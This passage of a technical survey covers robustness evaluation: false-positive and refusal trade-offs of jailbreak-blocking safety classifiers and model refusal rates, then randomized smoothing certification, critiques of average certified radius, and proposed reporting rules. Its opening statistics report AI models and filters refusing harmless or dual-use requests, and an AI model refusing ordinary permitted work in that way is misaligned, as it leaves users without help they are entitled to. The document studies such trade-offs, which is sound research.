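| Single exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The production system had the lowest vulnerability rate but refused more requests than either of the two systems before it, so part of its advantage over them could come from a stricter operating point, although it also needs much less computation. The vulnerability counts are also small. If the last-generation and production systems were equally vulnerable and the attempts were independent, the production system would have had one or none of their 14 vulnerabilities about 15% of the time. The attempts were not really independent, which makes the evidence weaker still.

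The refusal rate also depends on the requests used to measure it. At a threshold that refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations, the last-generation system refused 0.073% of production requests and the single exchange classifier refused 0.038%. The differences can be far larger for specialized questions. The filter in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the earlier paper on this approach, wrongly flagged 1.50% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad academic exam, and 26.05% of those from GPQA, which has much harder science questions. Someone running a service for chemists would learn little from the average refusal rate over all users.

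Cunningham and colleagues compare their production system's refusal rate of 0.050% with the 0.38% in the earlier paper. Their own implementation of the last-generation design refused only 0.073%, so the new design doesn't explain most of the difference between the two papers. That difference may have come from changes in the threshold, training or traffic.

The same trade-off applies to models that refuse requests without a separate filter. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports testing four models on malicious coding requests and on a mix of harmless and dual-use ones (those with both legitimate and harmful uses).

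| Model | Malicious requests refused | Success on harmless and dual-use requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.00% | 99.82% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.42% | 99.82% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.25% | 99.64% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.37% | 91.55% |

Claude Sonnet 5 looks the most robust when judged only by its refusal rate on malicious requests, which was about three points higher than Claude Opus 5's, but its success rate on the other requests was eight points lower.

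In the same card, Anthropic reported that its strongest safeguards reduced the success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 in a web browser from 31.5% to 0.08% of attempts. The table of browser results doesn't report what share of harmless actions the safeguards blocked, so it doesn't show how much they disrupt ordinary use.

A false positive therefore means something different for a per-input test, a judge and a filter, and its effect on reported robustness also differs.

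| Where it occurs | What a false positive is | Effect on reported robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Per-input test | An image passes although its failure probability exceeds κ | Raises it |
| Judge | A harmless response counts as harmful | Lowers it |
| Filter | The filter blocks a harmless request | No direct effect, but a threshold that allows more false positives also blocks more attacks, which raises it |

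## Reporting rules that have been proposed

An evaluator can shift a model's robustness score by tens of points just by changing the evaluation settings. Researchers have proposed rules to prevent this or at least make it visible. Some fix the settings for everyone, while others let authors choose them but call for more reported numbers or weaker claims.

### Fixed settings in randomized smoothing

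Research on randomized smoothing has used shared settings since 2019, so it shows what happens when a whole field adopts them. The smoothed label of an image is the one a classifier gives most often under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Cohen and colleagues proved that this label cannot change within a certain Euclidean distance of the image, called the certified radius.

Suppose the underlying classifier returns the label with probability p_A under noise, and an attacker then shifts the image by a distance r. The classifier that loses most from the shift is a linear one whose boundary is at right angles to the direction of the shift. Its probability of returning the label falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is less than

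R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)

At σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the certified radius is 1.16. A linear classifier is the worst case for a given p_A, so the guarantee holds for any network with the same p_A.

In practice, the procedure guesses the most common label from 100 draws, then computes a lower confidence limit on p_A from the usual 100,000 separate draws at α = 0.001. The formula uses this limit, and the procedure abstains if the limit is not above one half. The certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that get the correct label and a certified radius of at least r.

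This is the exact test from the earlier sections, with the tolerance expressed as a radius. A correctly labelled image has a certified radius of at least r when the upper limit on its failure probability is at most κ = Φ(−r/σ). At σ = 0.5, radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 correspond to tolerances of about 0.16, 0.023 and 0.0013. A graph of certified accuracy against radius is therefore the score curve S(κ) with r instead of κ on the horizontal axis.

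The lower limit on p_A is at most α^(1/n), so no image can have a certified radius above σ · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). The table gives this maximum as a multiple of σ.

| Draws per image | α = 0.001 | α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50 | 1.89 |
| 1,000 | 2.46 | 2.75 |
| 10,000 | 3.20 | 3.43 |
| 100,000 | 3.81 | 4.01 |

With 100,000 draws, making α fifty times larger adds only 0.2σ to the maximum certifiable radius. Cohen and colleagues likewise found in their ImageNet experiments that certified accuracy was not very sensitive to α. The number of draws matters more. At σ = 0.25, the maximum radius is 0.95 with 100,000 draws and 0.62 with 1,000, so an evaluator who used 1,000 draws would report a certified accuracy of zero at radius 0.75 for every network. The maximum grows slowly as draws are added. At α = 0.001, certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 draws, and 5σ takes 24 million.

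Because some certificates may be false, Cohen and colleagues describe how to convert the measured certified accuracy into a lower bound on the true one that holds with high probability, though they skip this step in their experiments. With 10,000 images and α = 0.001, the expected number of false certificates is at most ten, and if the draws are independent, there are at most 15 with 95% probability. The true certified accuracy is then no more than about 0.15 percentage points below the measured one.

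Common values of α and n still leave σ, the test images and the radius formula open. The formula above treats all the other labels as one rival. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* compares it with a version that uses the probability p_B of the runner-up label:

R = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

The runner-up version can certify an image even when p_A is below one half, as *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out. If the top label has a probability of 0.7 and the runner-up 0.1, the radius is 0.90σ with this version and 0.52σ with the simpler one. Both are valid, but in practice the runner-up version also needs an upper confidence limit on p_B.

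The abstention rate also depends on the number of draws. When Cohen and colleagues used a smoothed classifier to predict ImageNet labels without certifying a radius, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 draws, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000, all at α = 0.001.

### The average certified radius

Papers on randomized smoothing often summarize the curve as the average certified radius, which counts a wrong label or an abstention as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) argued in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that researchers should stop using it. They compared two classifiers on a hypothetical test set with two equally common classes. One always gives the same answer, so it is always right on half the images and always wrong on the rest. The other correctly labels 90% of the noisy copies of every image. The average radii below are for σ = 1 and α = 0.001.

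| Draws per image | Constant answer | Right 90% of the time on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

Which classifier scores higher changes twice as the number of draws grows. Beyond 200 draws, the constant classifier always scores higher, and at the usual 100,000 the scores are about 1.9 and 1.3. Its mean perturbed accuracy is 50%, compared with 90% for the other classifier.

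Sun and colleagues also proved that a constant classifier can have an arbitrarily large average radius. With K classes, a classifier that always predicts the most common one is correct on at least 1/K of the images, and its radius on each of those images grows without limit as the number of draws increases. However, the theorem matters little at realistic numbers of draws. On a test set with ten equally common classes and σ = 1, a constant classifier has an average radius of 0.38 with 100,000 draws per image. It would need more than 10¹⁷ draws per image to match the best CIFAR-10 result in their paper, 0.844.

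A more practical problem is that images the classifier already gets right almost every time dominate the average certified radius. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 on one image increases this average as much as raising p_A from 0 to 0.76 on another. The average certified radius is the area under the score curve when the radius is on the horizontal axis, and the mean perturbed accuracy is the area when κ is on that axis. Tolerances between 0.001 and 0.01 take up a fifth of the radius axis up to 3.81σ, but less than 1% of the κ axis.

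Sun and colleagues tested whether this had affected research by comparing specialized training methods with Gaussian training, which only adds noise to the training images. They also built a method that deliberately neglects hard images. It drops images with a low p_A partway through training, trains more often on images with large certified radii, and replaces random noise with nearby noise of the same size that causes an error. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5. SmoothAdv trains on attacked noisy images, and CAT-RS treats images differently according to the network's confidence.

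| Training | Average certified radius | Certified accuracy at radius 0 | At 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 4.8% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.684 | 65.3% | 49.9% | 33.7% | 12.9% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 20.6% |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 23.0% |

From top to bottom, the average radius rises while the share of images that the smoothed classifier gets right falls by more than nine points. The extra certificates at large radii are real, and Sun and colleagues accept that the field has made progress. But a reader who saw only the average would not know that raising it reduced accuracy on hard images.

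The claim of a new record on CIFAR-10 is weaker than the argument it supports. Over three runs, the method had mean radii of 0.561, 0.759 and 0.843 at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, compared with 0.562, 0.757 and 0.815 for CAT-RS. Only the lead at σ = 1.0 is clear. On ImageNet, the method did not set a record but recovered 85% to 97% of the earlier methods' gain over Gaussian training. A method that openly neglects hard images can thus achieve most of the gain in mean radius that better training produces, even without setting a record.

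The effect of dropping the hard images depended on σ. At σ = 0.5, dropping them left certified accuracy at radius zero almost unchanged, at 68.4%, and improved it at every larger radius. Using the error-causing noise alone lowered accuracy at radius zero to 63.4%. At σ = 1.0, where the method discarded 42% of the training images, dropping them alone lowered accuracy at radius zero by almost five points.

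Sun and colleagues also reviewed 13 smoothing papers from major conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten adapted the underlying model and claimed state-of-the-art results, and seven of those based the claim on the average radius without showing an improvement at every radius. Although fixed values of α and n had made the papers' numbers comparable, the average was still not a sound basis for ranking methods.

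For papers that share α and n, Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius over several values of σ. Cohen and colleagues had done this in their main ImageNet results, which were 49% at radius 0.5 with σ = 0.25, 37% at radius 1.0 with σ = 0.5, and 12% at radius 3.0 with σ = 1.0. The rule prevents an unsuitable σ from making a training method look weak. However, each figure may come from a different network, so a user who deploys only one can't expect to get all of these accuracies.

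One proposal for when α and n vary is to publish the distribution of p_A over the test images, estimated with about 100,000 draws per image. A reader can then estimate the certified accuracy for fewer draws without running the network. In the proposal's example, σ = 1, the radius is 0.5, and the reader wants the result for 100 draws at α = 0.01. An image then needs an observed p_A of at least 0.81. On the proposers' own network, 31.6% of images reach this level, which is reported as the expected certified accuracy.

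This conversion is approximate because it treats 0.81 as a sharp boundary for the true p_A. With 100 draws, an image with a p_A of 0.75 reaches the required count about 10% of the time, and one with a p_A of 0.85 misses it about 11% of the time. These errors partly cancel, but an exact calculation would weight every image by its chance of passing.

### More points on the curve

Robey et al. and Zhang et al. already report scores at three cutoffs, which makes it harder to hide a weakness by choosing a convenient κ. Readers can see that two curves cross, as they do for standard and PGD training, only if the chosen cutoffs lie on both sides of the crossing. A summary of the results may still give only one cutoff. For example, Robey et al. mention only the lead at κ = 0.01 in their list of contributions.

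Publishing the full curve removes the need to choose κ and takes almost no extra computation, since the evaluator has to count the errors on every image anyway. The curve still depends on the number of draws, n. With 100 draws, the observed error rates move in steps of 0.01, so the curve is flat between 0 and 0.01.

A full curve also permits a stricter rule for ranking. Sun and colleagues would call one smoothed model consistently better than another only if a larger share of its images reached each level of p_A from 0.5 to 1. Many pairs have no winner under this rule. At σ = 0.5, their own network had the highest average radius of the networks compared, but the lowest curve wherever p_A was below 0.75. Leaving such pairs unranked is reasonable, because the better choice depends on how often failures are acceptable in the application.

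Zhang and colleagues publish the mean perturbed accuracy beside the cutoff scores in PRBench. Readers need both to estimate how often the images that do not pass fail. For the standard ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the mean failure rate was 2.36%, and 10.18% of images did not pass at κ = 0.01. Each passing image fails on at most 1% of its perturbations, so the passing images contribute at most 0.90 percentage points of the mean failure rate. The other images contribute at least 1.46 points, which means they fail on between 14% and 23% of perturbations on average.

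### A shared benchmark or a stricter guarantee

A shared benchmark controls more settings than any of these rules, because one group runs the same code on every model. Zhang and colleagues publish a leaderboard and their code, which they designed so that others can add training methods. If everyone uses this code, the same choices apply to every network compared, including debatable ones such as leaving out images the network mislabels without noise. Such a choice can still favour one kind of network, as the reversals between restricted and all-image scores showed.

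A leaderboard also gives researchers a fixed measure to optimize. The history of the average certified radius suggests that they will find ways to improve their scores, including ways that users would not want. PRBench reduces this risk by reporting several measures besides robustness under noise, but ranking methods by its composite score would bring some of the risk back.

Mu and Lim let each evaluator choose κ and α, but their lower bound on the mean perturbed accuracy is usually higher when these values are stricter. They compare this freedom to formal verification, where groups may use different methods to prove a model robust. One method may prove less than another, but both proofs are valid.

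The comparison also shows that, under this rule, two groups can obtain different guarantees for the same model because one took more draws. Even for a classifier that makes no errors, raising the corrected guarantee from 90% to 99% takes about 20 times as many draws. Ranking models by their guarantees therefore has the same drawback as ranking them by average certified radius, since the order can depend on the sampling budget. Unlike average certified radius, however, a guarantee can exceed the true mean only through sampling error, so taking more draws cannot make a poor model look excellent.

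### Evidence for claims of superiority

The remaining proposal concerns what authors write about their numbers. Oh (2026), in *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, argues that a model with the best average has shown only that it has the best average. Readers of "state of the art" also expect a meaningful lead that appears on most tasks and does not depend on a few of them. Oh turns these expectations into three tests for a pair of models:

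- The effect size is the average lead divided by the standard deviation of the lead across tasks. It should be above 0.2.
- The win rate is the share of tasks on which the model with the better average wins. It should be above 60%.
- The breakdown point is the smallest share of tasks that someone would have to remove to reverse the ranking. It should be above 20%.

Oh calls a comparison fragile if it fails any of these tests. Oh applied them to the top models on ten public leaderboards for language, speech, vision, tabular data and time series, none of which measures robustness to perturbations. The share of fragile comparisons ranged from 39% on MMLU, an academic exam, to 75% on a time-series benchmark scored by squared error. Scoring the same time-series models on the same datasets by absolute error gave 62%, so the choice of metric affected how many comparisons were fragile.

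Across all ten leaderboards, about 890 of the 1,702 comparisons (52%) were fragile. This supports Oh's statement that more than half of the comparisons fail at least one test, although the rate is below half on four of the leaderboards. Oh also writes that the rates stay above 50% on all ten even with the most lenient thresholds, which cannot be right if four are already below 50% at the default thresholds.

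The thresholds are partly subjective. MMLU has 57 subjects, so a ranking counts as fragile if removing the 11 subjects most favourable to the leader would reverse it. Few people would expect a ranking to keep its order after that removal when the models' scores are close. Oh does not claim that a model must pass the tests, and accepts that a failure may reflect varied tasks rather than weak evidence.

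The tests are easy to apply to robustness scores but need enough separate results. In PRBench, PGD is slightly ahead of TRADES at κ = 0.1 and 0.05 and slightly behind at κ = 0.01. If the three cutoffs are treated as tasks, PGD has a slightly better average and wins two out of three, so it passes the win-rate test. Removing a single cutoff reverses the ranking, but PGD still passes the breakdown test because one task out of three is more than 20%. For the same reason, no comparison with fewer than five tasks can fail that test. Only the effect size, about 0.02, shows how little the lead means.

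Cutoffs are poor substitutes for tasks because all three scores come from the same images and often the same random draws. Datasets would be better, and an author could report how many datasets a method leads on at each cutoff and radius. This requires no new experiments if the scores already exist.

Oh asks authors to write "ranks first on this benchmark" when that is all they have shown, and to give win rates and effect sizes beside the claim. Reviewers would check whether the wording matches the statistics, and conferences would add this check to their submission checklists. Oh models these rules on clinical medicine, where the CONSORT checklist requires researchers to disclose how they ran a trial, and the GRADE framework separates the quality of evidence from the strength of a recommendation. Oh thinks that authors have little reason to act alone, because a cautious claim competes with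 bolder ones for publication.

The next table compares the rules. The radius, the noise and the choice of images stay free under most of them.

| Rule | Who uses or proposes it | What it controls | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common α and n | Cohen and colleagues, later smoothing papers | Confidence level, number of draws, test | σ, radii, radius formula, images |
| Several cutoffs | Robey and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues | Much of the effect of κ | n, decision rule, ε, noise, images |
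| Full distribution | Sun and colleagues | All of κ, and α where n is large | σ or ε, noise, images |
| Mean beside the score | Zhang and colleagues | Gives one number without κ or α | ε, noise, images |
| Shared code and leaderboard | Zhang and colleagues | All evaluation settings | Training choices |
| Guarantee on the mean | Mu and Lim | The reward for a lenient κ or α | n, ε, noise, images |
| Matching claims to evidence | Oh | The wording of the claim | All evaluation settings |

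### An example report

An evaluator can combine several of these rules with little extra work. The following report describes an imaginary classifier tested on CIFAR-10. The last column gives a precedent or a statistical reason for including each entry.

| Item | Entry | Precedent or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Norm and radius | Largest change to any colour value (the L∞ norm), ε = 8/255 | Mu and Lim |
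| Perturbation distribution | Independent uniform noise, drawn afresh for every image | Zhang and colleagues name the distribution; fresh draws keep the errors independent |
| Inputs counted | All test images, including those mislabelled without noise | Robey and colleagues |
| Number of images, N | 10,000 | Mu and Lim |
| Clean accuracy | 94.3% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Tolerances, κ | 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01 | Robey and colleagues |
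| False-positive rate, α | 0.05 for each image, with no correction for testing many | Mu and Lim define α; the note on correction follows from the union bound |
| Draws per image, n | 1,000 | Cohen and colleagues state theirs |
| Test | One-sided exact binomial test | Mu and Lim |
| Stopping rule | None, with n fixed in advance | Repeated checks raise the false-positive rate |
| Undecided images | Count as not robust | Mu and Lim |
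| Scores | 90.3%, 88.3% and 81.0% | Follow from the counts |
| Mean perturbed accuracy | 94.0% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Error counts | A file with one row per image, giving the number of errors and whether the clean label was correct | Sun and colleagues published the data behind their distributions |

The file needs only two short entries for each of the 10,000 images. Grouped into ranges, the error counts are as follows.

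| Errors in 1,000 draws | Images |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7,200 |
| 1 | 400 |
| 2 to 4 | 500 |
| 5 to 10 | 300 |
| 11 to 29 | 350 |
| 30 to 38 | 80 |
| 39 to 50 | 70 |
| 51 to 71 | 90 |
| 72 to 84 | 40 |
| 85 to 100 | 50 |
| 101 to 1,000 | 920 |

To recompute the score with other settings, a reader works out how many errors the new rule permits and counts the images with that many or fewer. At κ = 0.1 and α = 0.05, for example, the exact test permits up to 84 errors, and 9,030 images meet that limit.

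| Rule | κ = 0.1 | κ = 0.05 | κ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact test, α = 0.05 | 90.3% (84 errors permitted) | 88.3% (38) | 81.0% (4) |
| Exact test, α = 0.001 | 89.9% (71) | 87.5% (29) | 76.0% (1) |
| Direct comparison of k/n with κ | 90.8% (100) | 89.0% (50) | 84.0% (10) |

The scores range from 76.0% to 90.8%, all from the same 10 million runs of the classifier. The note about clean labels also lets a reader recompute a score over only the 9,430 correctly labelled images. If 9,000 of the 9,030 images that pass at κ = 0.1 had a correct clean label, that score would be 95.4%. A reader could compare it with a PRBench score if the other settings matched.

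Readers can also use the counts to compare the results with those of a paper that used fewer draws. If an image has 20 errors in 1,000 draws, a random 100 of those draws will contain at most one error about 39% of the time. Adding up these probabilities over all the images gives the average score the evaluator would have obtained with 100 draws and one permitted error. This calculation accounts for the chance that an image near the limit passes or fails, whereas Sun and colleagues' conversion uses a sharp boundary.

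The number of draws limits how small a tolerance a reader can apply to existing results. With 1,000 draws and α = 0.05, no image can pass at a tolerance below about 0.003, however robust it is. At α = 0.001, the limit is about 0.007. A score at a tolerance of κ = 0.001 would require at least 2,995 draws per image at α = 0.05, so someone would have to run the classifier again. They would also have to run it again to get a score for a different radius or kind of noise.
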